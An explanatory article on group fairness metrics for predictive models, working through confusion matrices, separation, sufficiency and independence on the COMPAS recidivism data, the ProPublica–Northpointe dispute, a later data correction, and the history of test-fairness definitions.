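# Group fairness metrics in machine learning: error rates, conflicts between metrics, and due process

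## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of complaint

Group fairness metrics compare how a predictive model treats different groups of people, such as Black and white defendants or male and female job applicants. Some compare how often the model flags members of each group, and how often it does so wrongly. Others compare what a given score means in each group. Banks, employers, courts and welfare agencies use such models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, release before trial or a benefit, so a wrong prediction can harm the person concerned.

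Psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, according to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018). The current literature began to grow rapidly in 2016, when journalists and the maker of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, disagreed over whether the tool was biased against Black defendants. Each side relied on a different metric, and mathematicians soon showed that no realistic tool could satisfy both.

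The groups are usually protected groups, whose members share a trait such as race, sex, religion or disability. The law restricts unequal treatment based on that trait. The letter A stands for the trait.

### From past cases to a score

A learning algorithm builds a predictive model from records of past cases whose outcomes are known. For a pretrial risk tool, each record might hold facts the court knew at the time, such as age, earlier convictions and missed court dates, along with an outcome Y, which is 1 if police arrested the person again within two years and 0 if they did not. The algorithm looks for a formula that turns the facts into a number close to Y. Least squares, a simple algorithm, picks the formula that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between that number and Y. The score, written S, is the number the formula gives for a new person whose outcome is not yet known.

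With unlimited records, a court could score a defendant without a formula, by finding everyone who shared the defendant's exact facts and calculating the share who had a new arrest. That share is the ideal score, P(Y = 1 | X = x), where Y = 1 means a new arrest and X stands for the facts. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, compares it to a lookup table with a row for each combination of facts. But thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations, so most people have no exact match in the records and the model has to extrapolate from people who resemble them. A score of 0.4 therefore describes a class of people who look alike on paper, about 40% of whom should have a new arrest.

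Leaving A out of the facts does not prevent the model from using information about it. In the textbook's example, visiting pinterest.com once had a small correlation with being female. One such signal is weak evidence of a person's sex, but the many signals in a browsing history can together predict it with high accuracy.

A score is not yet a decision. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the model then flags everyone whose score passes it, with a label such as "higher risk". The right threshold depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let a false alarm cost F and a missed case cost M. Flagging a person with score s brings a false alarm with probability 1 − s, and not flagging that person brings a miss with probability s. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

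s × M > (1 − s) × F, that is, when s > F / (F + M).

The threshold is 1/2 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1/3 if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. No dataset contains F and M, so someone must choose them by judging how many people it is acceptable to detain needlessly to prevent one crime. The formula also assumes that a given mistake is equally bad whoever suffers it. Mitchell and colleagues doubt this, since being denied a loan for an education is likely to affect a person's life very differently from being denied a similar loan for a holiday home.

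In practice, a flag often goes to a person. A judge who sees "higher risk" can still release the defendant, set bail or order supervision. Much of the research reduces these options to release or detention, and most metrics describe the flag itself, before a judge acts on it.

### One hundred people in a table

In an invented group of 100 defendants, the model gives 25 people a score of 0.8, 25 a score of 0.4 and 50 a score of 0.2. If the scores are accurate, 20 people in the first set are arrested again, along with 10 in the second and 10 in the third, for a total of 40. With the threshold at 1/3, the model flags the 50 people who scored 0.8 or 0.4. Sorting everyone by flag and by outcome gives a table called a confusion matrix.

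| | New arrest (Y = 1) | No new arrest (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 40 (true negatives) | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

"Positive" here means only that the model flagged someone, which is bad for a defendant. Lending often uses the opposite convention, in which Y = 1 means repayment and a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults.

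Four rates follow from the matrix, each with its own denominator. The last column shows the same people and scores with the threshold raised to 1/2, so the model flags only the 25 people who scored 0.8.

| Rate | Definition | Denominator | Threshold 1/3 | Threshold 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | P(Y = 1) | Everyone in the group | 40/100 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | P(flag given Y = 0) | People with no new arrest | 20/60 = 33% | 5/60 = 8% |
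| False negative rate (FNR) | P(no flag given Y = 1) | People with a new arrest | 10/40 = 25% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | P(Y = 1 given flag) | Flagged people | 30/50 = 60% | 20/25 = 80% |

Most confusion about these metrics comes from the denominators. At the lower threshold, the model flagged 20 people whom police did not arrest again. They make up 33% of everyone with no new arrest, which is the false positive rate, and 40% of everyone flagged, which is the false discovery rate (1 minus the PPV). Even specialists mix up the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait, but that is the false discovery rate.

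Rates with different denominators matter to different people. A defendant who would stay out of trouble wants to know the chance that the model will flag such a person anyway, which is the FPR. A judge looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is the PPV. Mitchell and colleagues associate the first kind of rate with the people being judged and the second with the decision-maker, who cannot know the outcome when deciding.

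Raising the threshold results in 15 fewer false alarms but misses 10 more people who are later arrested again. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm, the lower threshold is better, with a weighted total of 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 compared with 5 + 2 × 20 = 45 for the higher one. If both mistakes count equally, the higher threshold is better, with a total of 25 compared with 30. The base rate is 40% at both thresholds because it depends on the group and its records, not on the model.

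### What an arrest record leaves out

All of these rates depend on treating the recorded outcome as the truth. A court concerned with public safety wants to predict crime, but the records contain arrests. Several steps separate a crime from an arrest, and the crime can go unrecorded at any of them.

The absence of a new arrest is weak evidence that someone has committed no new crime, because victims do not report every crime and police solve only some of those they know about. Using the US government's household survey, Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimate that police learned of about 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes that year, by arrest or by "exceptional means",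 such as when the suspect has died. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, estimate about 2.16 million violent victimizations other than simple assault. The FBI estimates 413,991 arrests for violent crime in the same year, or about one for every five victimizations. This comparison is rough, since the FBI's category includes murder and the survey's does not, an arrest can cover several crimes, and several people can be arrested for the same one.

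This changes the matrix. Suppose that 10 of the 60 people with no new arrest committed a crime that police never solved, and that the model had flagged 8 of those 10. When we measure against crimes instead of arrests, the base rate becomes 50%, the false positive rate falls from 33% to 12/50, or 24%, and the PPV rises from 60% to 76%, even though the model is the same. If police miss more crimes in one group than in another, a comparison of the two groups' error rates will partly reflect differences in policing.

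Which group the distortion favours depends on the crime. For drug and traffic offences, which police find largely by looking for them, there is ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. Many researchers have so preferred to predict arrests for violent crime, on the theory that police have less discretion there. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that theory in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using incidents known to police in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each with a single offender and a single victim, all recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with white offenders and 42% of those with Black offenders. For robbery the figures were 36% and 19%, while for murder and rape the gaps were small.

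Much of the difference came from geography. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assault cases in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in those cases were Black, and in 54% of cases in and around Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. A risk tool trained on violent arrests could thus understate offending among Black defendants, while one trained on drug arrests could overstate it. Arrest records also include people arrested by mistake, and Fogliato and colleagues had no data to count those cases.

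*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It estimates that in the COMPAS data the recorded reoffending rates of otherwise similar Black and white people differ by 12% to 19%, depending on the method, and it attributes the gap mainly to biased arrests. As partial support, it cites another study that found a racial gap of about 11% in pretrial detention. The paper rightly does not call this evidence conclusive, because a similar gap in detention does not show what caused the gap in arrests, and people who match on every recorded trait may still differ in unrecorded ways.

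Some outcomes are missing from the data. A defendant in jail cannot be arrested for a new crime outside, and an applicant whom a bank turned down never gets the chance to repay. Developers typically train a model on the people whom earlier officials released or approved, then apply it to everyone. If judges never released a certain kind of defendant, developers must either extrapolate from the defendants who were released or assume that the judges were right about everyone they detained of that kind.

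### Two kinds of complaint

The 20 people whom the model flagged and police did not arrest again might object to their treatment in two ways. They might make a comparative complaint, that they were treated worse than other people, or a non-comparative one, that they were treated worse than anyone should be. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who observed in 1974 that what a person is due only sometimes depends on what other people get.

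Suppose a second group has a false positive rate of 15%, against 33% in the first. Members of the first group have a possible comparative complaint. An agency could remove the disparity by lowering the second group's threshold until its false positive rate also reached 33%. Nobody in the first group would be better off, and more people in the second would face a false alarm, each with a non-comparative complaint. Conversely, error rates of 1% and 2% might each be tolerable, but the difference between them could still require an explanation. Group fairness metrics only compare groups, so a model can satisfy any of them and still be too inaccurate to use on anybody.

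The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several non-comparative complaints. The most direct is that the model performs badly overall, or that a generally good model is wrong about one person. Someone may also object to being judged on statistics about people like them, to the absence of a human decision-maker, or to a result that nobody can explain. An explanation is useful because a person who knows which facts lowered their score can point out that one of them is false. Some philosophers think that respect for the person requires an explanation even when it would not lead to a correction.

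All of these complaints need a standard that is hard to set. "Worse than you should treat anyone" presupposes a level of care that everyone is owed, but human judges also make mistakes and generalise. If a flawed model errs less often than the official it replaced, it is not obvious that a person harmed by its errors has a grievance, or what would remedy it. A comparative complaint avoids this problem because its standard is how the other group is treated.

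Some writers use "fairness" only for comparative complaints and call the others matters of justice. According to the encyclopedia, the two kinds of complaint largely fall under separate clauses in US constitutional law. The equal protection clause covers whether the state treats a person as well as it treats others, while the due process clause covers whether it treats a person as it should. Due process also requires fair procedures, such as notice, reasons and a hearing, before the state takes away someone's liberty, property or benefits.

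### What different kinds of evidence can establish

No single method can settle complaints of both kinds. A mathematical proof can show that no model meets a certain combination of metrics when base rates differ. Moral argument is needed to decide which of the remaining inequalities wrong anyone. Experiments on benchmark datasets can show how imposing a metric affects accuracy and each group's errors, if the recorded outcomes are reliable. An outside audit can show that a deployed system treats groups differently, but a clean result does not prove that the system is fair, as *Testing discrimination in practice*, another chapter of the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook, warns. A field trial that randomly assigns real applicants or defendants to different procedures can show how the use of a score affects them. The legal record shows which complaints courts have recognised and what they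 ordered officials to do about them.

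## The main group metrics, worked on the COMPAS data

In May 2016, the US newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that concluded the risk tool COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe (now equivant), reports in its *Response to ProPublica* that it analysed the same records and "unequivocally rejects" the finding. The two sides agreed on most of the numbers but disagreed about which ones to compare, and almost every common group metric came up in the argument.

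### The records from Broward County

Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in 2008, hoping to relieve its crowded jails. The sheriff's office scored nearly everyone soon after booking and passed the scores to the judges who decided on pretrial release. Defendants answer some of the 137 items on the COMPAS questionnaire, and the rest are filled in from criminal records. The items include whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends use illegal drugs, but not race. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items are used to identify a person's needs, not to calculate the risk score. The company does not publish its formula.

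*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. ProPublica then searched the county's criminal records up to April 1, 2016 for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. It checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The analysis defined a recidivist as anyone with a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date.

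COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica merged medium and high into one category, "higher risk", because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. The flag is therefore a score of 5 or more.

*Machine Bias* opened by comparing two people. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had taken a child's bicycle, scored 8 and had no new charges two years later. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted some tools. He scored 3 and later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse. Borden was a false positive and Prater a false negative. Reporters can find such a pair in the records of any imperfect tool, so the case for bias depends on how often each kind of error occurs in each group.

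| | Low score | Higher-risk score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

These are 6,150 of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's two-year data; the rest belonged to other racial groups. The base rate is 51% among Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% among white defendants (966 of 2,454). Every metric for the flag is calculated from these eight counts. The formulas below apply to one group at a time, and a tool satisfies a metric if the result is the same in every group.

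| Metric | What must be equal | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged: P(flag) | 2,174/3,696 = 59% | 854/2,454 = 35% |
| Equalized odds, first half | FPR: P(flag given Y = 0) | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| Equalized odds, second half | FNR: P(no flag given Y = 1) | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Predictive parity | PPV: P(Y = 1 given flag) | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |
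| Equal negative predictive value (NPV) | P(Y = 0 given no flag) | 990/1,522 = 65% | 1,139/1,600 = 71% |
| Equal accuracy | P(flag and Y = 1, or no flag and Y = 0) | 2,359/3,696 = 64% | 1,644/2,454 = 67% |
| Treatment equality | False negatives ÷ false positives | 532/805 = 0.66 | 461/349 = 1.32 |

Researchers have proposed dozens of metrics, but the textbook chapter *Classification* reduces most of them to three families, called independence, separation and sufficiency. Each requires two things to be statistically independent (written ⊥), meaning that knowing one doesn't help you guess the other.

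### Independence: how often each group is flagged

The independence family requires the score S to be statistically independent of the group A, written S ⊥ A. For a flag, this is demographic parity, which requires P(flag given A = a) to be the same for every group a. COMPAS is far from meeting it. The tool flagged 2,174 Black defendants and would have had to flag about 1,290 to match the white rate of 35%.

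This metric suits someone who objects to how often their group is flagged, regardless of what its members go on to do. Unlike every other metric in the table, its formula does not contain Y and so does not depend on the arrest records, which means errors in those records cannot distort it.

Leaving out Y is also demographic parity's main weakness. *Classification* describes a company that hires at the same rate from two groups, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company meets demographic parity, but the careless hires are more likely to fail, and their group gets a bad track record. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds the metric hard to justify for predicting reoffending and sets it aside. She considers it better suited to hiring or admissions, where US regulators' four-fifths rule similarly compares selection rates.

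A variant called conditional demographic parity requires equal flag rates only among people with the same value of some attribute W, such as the number of earlier convictions. Formally, P(flag given W = w, A = a) must be the same for every group. The result depends on the choice of W. If heavier policing produced some of the convictions, comparing only people with the same number of convictions will hide part of the disparity. Likewise, an employer who wanted to discriminate could demand more education than the job needs, then point to equal hiring rates among equally educated applicants.

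### Separation: errors among people with the same outcome

Separation requires that the score be unrelated to the group among people with the same outcome (S ⊥ A given Y). For a flag, this is equalized odds, which means equal false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica based its case on this comparison. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, against 23% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had a low score, against 28% of Black defendants. For either recorded outcome, Black defendants were scored as higher risk more often than white defendants.

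Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that covers only people who merit the favourable decision. For a defendant, the favourable decision is a low score, and the people who merit it, on this measure, are those with no new arrest. Of these, 55% of Black defendants and 77% of white defendants received a low score, which is 1 minus the FPR for each group. In lending, where a flag usually means approval, equal opportunity concerns the true positive rate instead, which is 1 minus the FNR. The harm also depends on what officials do with a score. Chouldechova points out that some agencies use high scores to decide who gets help with rehabilitation, in which case a flag may be a benefit.

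Separation matters most to defendants with no later offense on record. When it is violated, some of them can complain that defendants of another race who also had no later offense on record were less likely to be flagged.

The table in *Machine Bias* gave the false positive rates under the label "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which could describe three different quantities. The first is the false positive rate, which is 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The second is the share of all defendants who had a higher-risk score and no new arrest, which is 22% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants. The third is the share of flagged people who had no new arrest, which is higher for white defendants, at 41%, than for Black defendants, at 37%. Northpointe accused ProPublica of passing off the first quantity as the third. ProPublica's *Technical Response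 to Northpointe* denies this, and the figures were correct, but the label was easy to misread.

Northpointe also objected to the threshold, arguing that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied that the disparity was "starker" if only high scores counted, because the rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. With that change, the ratio between the rates rises from about two to about three, but the gap falls from 21 percentage points to 11. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of thresholds.

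She adds that a high threshold is hard to reconcile with published estimates that a missed reoffender costs 2.6 to 15 times as much as a false alarm. By the formula F / (F + M), the lowest estimate would justify flagging anyone whose chance of a new arrest exceeds 28%, and the highest would lower that threshold to 6%. In ProPublica's data, 31% of the people with *low* scores had a new arrest. Accepting these estimates would therefore mean flagging most defendants, which is a reason to examine the estimates as closely as the tool.

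ProPublica also ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike on several recorded facts at once. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether they were arrested again. The 45% figure applies to men aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no earlier offences and no later arrest. The published coefficients imply that a white man with this record has an 18% chance of a higher-risk score and a Black man has a 26% chance. Northpointe called the regression misspecified, and ProPublica replied that it was meant to explain scores, not to predict arrests. The regression compares people with the same outcome, so it is a finer test of separation and does not show whether a score of 7 means the same thing for both groups.

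All of these comparisons depend on the threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines a version of separation that needs no threshold, called balance. Balance for the negative class means that the average score of people with Y = 0, written E(S given Y = 0, A = a), is the same for every group a. Balance for the positive class is the same condition for people with Y = 1. If balance for the negative class fails, people with Y = 0 in one group get higher scores on average than those in another, even though, in the paper's words, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

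### Sufficiency: what a score means in each group

Sufficiency reverses the comparison and requires that, among people with the same score, the outcome be unrelated to the group (Y ⊥ A given S). When this holds, a judge who knows the score learns nothing more about the chance of a new arrest from the defendant's race. This metric suits the official, who sees the score and has to interpret it.

For a flag, sufficiency requires both predictive values to be equal across groups. Predictive parity requires this only for flagged people, and it was central to Northpointe's defence. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. By a standard test, this gap is at the edge of what chance could produce in samples of this size. The gap among defendants with low scores is harder to attribute to chance, since 35% of Black defendants and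 29% of white defendants had a new arrest. Both rates are higher for Black defendants, so a judge who read the labels without regard to race would slightly underestimate their risk of a new arrest relative to white defendants'.

ProPublica argued the opposite, that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It based this on each group's likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. Its own counts contradict this conclusion. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag multiplies the odds of a new arrest, and the two groups start from different odds. A flag raises the odds from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants and from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants. The increase is larger for white defendants, but flagged Black defendants still have a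 higher risk of a new arrest.

Calibration within groups is a stricter condition for scores that are meant to be probabilities. It requires P(Y = 1 given S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and every group a. For example, among defendants with a score of 0.4, 40% of the Black defendants and 40% of the white defendants must have a new arrest. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if a score of 0.4 means a 50% chance of a new arrest in one group and a 30% chance in another, officials have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

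A COMPAS score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of a new arrest, so researchers could not test this condition on the raw scores. They instead tested whether each score from 1 to 10 corresponded to the same rate of new arrests in both groups. Chouldechova calls this weaker condition calibration and found that it roughly held. The difference is small in practice, because the owner of a tool that passes the weaker test can satisfy the stricter one by replacing each score with the rate of new arrests observed among people who have it.

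A calibrated tool can still have unequal predictive values and unbalanced scores across groups. One example is the invented group of 100 defendants with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, compared with a second group in which fewer people have the top score.

| Score | First group: people | First group: new arrests | Second group: people | Second group: new arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
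| 0.4 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 100 | 34 |

Every score is exactly right in both groups. With the threshold at 1/3, the model flags 50 people in each group, so it meets demographic parity. But its PPV is 60% in the first group, where 30 of the 50 flagged people have a new arrest, and 48% in the second, where 24 of the 50 do. The scores also fail balance for the positive class. People with a new arrest have an average score of 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in the second, because more of those in the first group have the top score.

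A tool can also be calibrated without distinguishing between individuals of the same race. Suppose a tool ignored every fact except race and gave all Black defendants a score of 0.51 and all white defendants 0.39. By ProPublica's counts, it would be calibrated within both groups. With a threshold of 1/2, it would flag every Black defendant and no white defendants. COMPAS is much better than that, but the example shows why a company cannot rebut a charge of bias by proving only that its tool is calibrated.

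Ordinary training tends to produce sufficiency without special effort, so passing the test is not much of an achievement. *Classification* shows this with a standard model that predicts income from US census data. With no fairness constraint, the model's scores were close to calibrated for Black, white and Asian people and for men and women. The result depends on the model's inputs including a person's group or other facts that predict it.

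COMPAS came close to satisfying sufficiency by race, but not by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a "high" score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same label. A judge who took the label at face value would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Sufficiency and separation conflict in these records because the base rates differ between groups. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool with equal PPVs must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both.

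### Accuracy and the balance of mistakes

Overall accuracy is the share of people for whom the flag matched the outcome, 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. It belongs to none of the three families because it counts both correct flags and correct non-flags, then divides by everyone. ProPublica wrote that COMPAS "correctly predicted recidivism" for 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants, but those figures are PPVs. ProPublica's overall figure of 61%, which *Machine Bias* called "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", is also a PPV. Accuracy across all 7,214 defendants was 65%. Confusing the two metrics reverses the comparison between groups, because COMPAS has a higher PPV for Black defendants but higher accuracy for white defendants.

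According to a later reanalysis by the economist Matias Barenstein, one of Northpointe's main complaints was that ProPublica had not reported accuracy by race, which was similar for the two groups. But accuracy does not distinguish between types of mistake, and the mix of mistakes differed by race. False alarms made up 60% of the 1,337 mistakes COMPAS made about Black defendants and 43% of the 810 it made about white defendants.

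Accuracy is even less informative when the outcome is rare. COMPAS has a separate score for violent reoffending, which ProPublica tested on 6,454 people. Of these, 11% had a new arrest for a violent crime. The score classified 70% of the sample correctly, but a useless tool that flagged nobody would have been right for 89%. *Machine Bias* called the violence score "remarkably unreliable" because only 20% of flagged people had such an arrest. This PPV is low, but it is still 1.7 times the arrest rate for violent crime in the whole sample.

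Concordance measures how well a tool ranks people, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a person who reoffends has a higher score than a person who does not, so 50% is no better than chance. ProPublica found 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. An earlier study by Northpointe had found 69% and 67%. By this measure, COMPAS ranked people only moderately well, and about equally well in both groups.

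Northpointe made a similar point with ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It argued that the curves for Black and white defendants were so alike that they disproved the charge of bias. ProPublica answered that the company had smoothed the curves and so hidden some of the difference. Even identical curves would not have settled the dispute, because a single threshold can put two groups at different points on the same curve. At a threshold score of 5, the false positive rate is 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the true positive rates are 72% and 52%. If the curves were identical, officials could give both groups the same rates only by setting a different threshold for each.

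Treatment equality compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups. COMPAS missed two reoffenders for every three false alarms among Black defendants, and four for every three among white defendants. Some people read the ratio as showing how many false alarms a tool allows in order to avoid one miss. On that reading, COMPAS allowed more false alarms per avoided miss for Black defendants. But the ratio equals (FNR × p) / (FPR × (1 − p)), so it depends on the base rate p as well as the error rates. If the error rates had been identical in both groups, the ratio would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, but it was actually half as high.

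### The mistake in the data

All of these figures come from a dataset with a serious error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates when the county scored people. ProPublica's records ended on April 1, 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after April 1, 2014 for a full two years. It correctly dropped those with no new arrest but kept those who had one. The data therefore include 998 people, almost a third of all the recidivists, who would have been dropped if they had not reoffended.

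Without them, the two-year recidivism rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect on the metrics varies a good deal.

| | Black: original | Black: corrected | White: original | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| NPV | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 62% | 67% | 69% |

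The 998 extra recidivists cannot change the FPR, because its denominator contains only people with no new arrest and all 998 had one. The FNR barely changed, because 62% of the extra recidivists had higher-risk scores, almost the same as the 63% among the other recidivists. The PPV is the share of flagged people who are recidivists, so adding recidivists inflated it.

Barenstein's correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding intact but somewhat weakens Northpointe's. The share of flagged people who had no new arrest rises from 39% to nearly half. The gap in PPV between Black and white defendants grows from about 4 points to about 6, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and the gap in accuracy doubles. Northpointe had used the same data without noticing the mistake, as had the many researchers who used it as a benchmark. Chouldechova's proof is unaffected because it requires only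 a difference in base rates, which remains about 13 points.

### What one county's records can show

The corrected records show that in Broward County, people with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely to have a higher-risk score if they were Black, but they do not show why. The outcome they record is arrest, which can differ from whether someone committed a crime. As *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) notes, the data also contain nothing about defendants' incomes or access to community support, so they cannot explain why the base rates differ.

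The data also don't show that the 805 Black false positives were wrongly jailed. John Hurley, the judge who ran most of the county's pretrial release hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS in a couple of years. He had raised Borden's bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, and she spent two nights in jail, but he could not recall whether her score had influenced him. Across the county, people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but ProPublica acknowledged that this may have been because they were poorer and less able to pay bond. Measuring the scores' effect would require comparing similar defendants whose judges did and did not see the scores.

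Where judges acted on the scores, the scores may have altered the outcomes used to check them. Barenstein cites research by Bo Cowgill which found that longer bail time affects whether a person reoffends. If a high score leads to a longer stay in jail, and the stay makes a new arrest more likely, the score helps cause the outcome it predicted. The data also has gaps. ProPublica left out 756 people for no apparent reason, and it is unclear whether the records include crimes committed in other states.

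Data from one county can't establish how COMPAS performs elsewhere, but studies of other tools have found similar patterns. ProPublica cites a 2006 study of a rival tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, among 532 men in a work-release programme. The tool wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men. According to Chouldechova, early research on a federal tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, found that its scores were calibrated by race, as COMPAS scores were, but not by sex.

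Researchers kept using the Broward data to test new fairness methods long after these problems were known. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) does so while acknowledging heavy criticism of the data for measurement errors and distance from real criminal justice outcomes. A method that equalises error rates on these records has done so only for arrests in one county in 2013 and 2014. If its developers used ProPublica's two-year file uncorrected, the records also included 998 people who should have been left out.

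## Proofs that the metrics conflict

### Test fairness, 1966 to 1976

Psychologists proved that two fairness metrics conflict in 1971, 45 years before the argument over COMPAS. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had banned racial discrimination by universities that took federal money and by larger employers. Critics asked whether entrance and hiring tests broke the new law, and test researchers began to define bias mathematically. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the decade of work that followed.

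Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, proposed the first quantitative definition in 1966. She fit a single line to predict students' college grades from their test scores, and called a test biased if that line consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for one group. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Her definition is a forerunner of sufficiency, because it requires a score to mean the same thing in each group.

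Robert Thorndike and others objected that Cleary's definition ignored error rates, which can differ when one group succeeds more often than another. In 1971 Thorndike proposed comparing the number of people selected with the number who would succeed, (TP + FP) / (TP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) made the same comparison for COMPAS. The tool flagged 114 Black defendants for every 100 who were arrested again, and 88 white defendants for every 100 who were.

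In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed selecting the same share of each group's members who would succeed, which is now called equal opportunity. That year, Robert Linn described, but did not recommend, equal positive predictive values, now called predictive parity. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal true positive and true negative rates together, which is now called equalized odds.

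In his 1971 proof, Richard Darlington used correlations to put the early definitions into a common form. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Each definition specifies how strongly the score S may correlate with the group A. The last column of this table shows the result if success has a correlation of 0.2 with the group and 0.5 with the score.

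| Definition | Permitted r(A, S) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's (similar to sufficiency) | r(A, Y) / r(S, Y) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | r(A, Y) | 0.2 |
| Darlington's addition (similar to separation) | r(A, Y) × r(S, Y) | 0.1 |
| No correlation (similar to independence) | 0 | 0 |

Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if r(A, Y) / r(S, Y) = r(A, Y). This happens only when success is uncorrelated with the group, r(A, Y) = 0, or the test predicts success perfectly, r(S, Y) = 1. The 2016 theorems have the same two exceptions. The table also shows that a test that predicts success less well may differ more between groups under Cleary's definition but must differ less under Darlington's. If the test's correlation with success fell to 0.1, Cleary's definition would require a correlation of 2 with the group, which is impossible. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the correlation formulas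 for Cleary's definition and Darlington's addition hold only if the variables follow a joint normal distribution, which makes this proof narrower than the later ones.

Research on such definitions nearly stopped after the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to them in 1976. Researchers had several incompatible definitions and no agreed way to choose among them. Linn argued that each definition contained hidden value judgments. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace group parity with an explicit calculation of social benefit, which would include the value of reducing disadvantage.

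Test makers turned to the narrower problem of finding individual questions that equally able people from different groups answer correctly at different rates. They usually measured ability by the total score on the same test, so this method could not reveal a bias that all the questions shared. In 2001, Cole and a co-author wrote that the research had found no statistic that could "unambiguously indicate whether or not an item is fair".

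### The modern theorems and their exceptions

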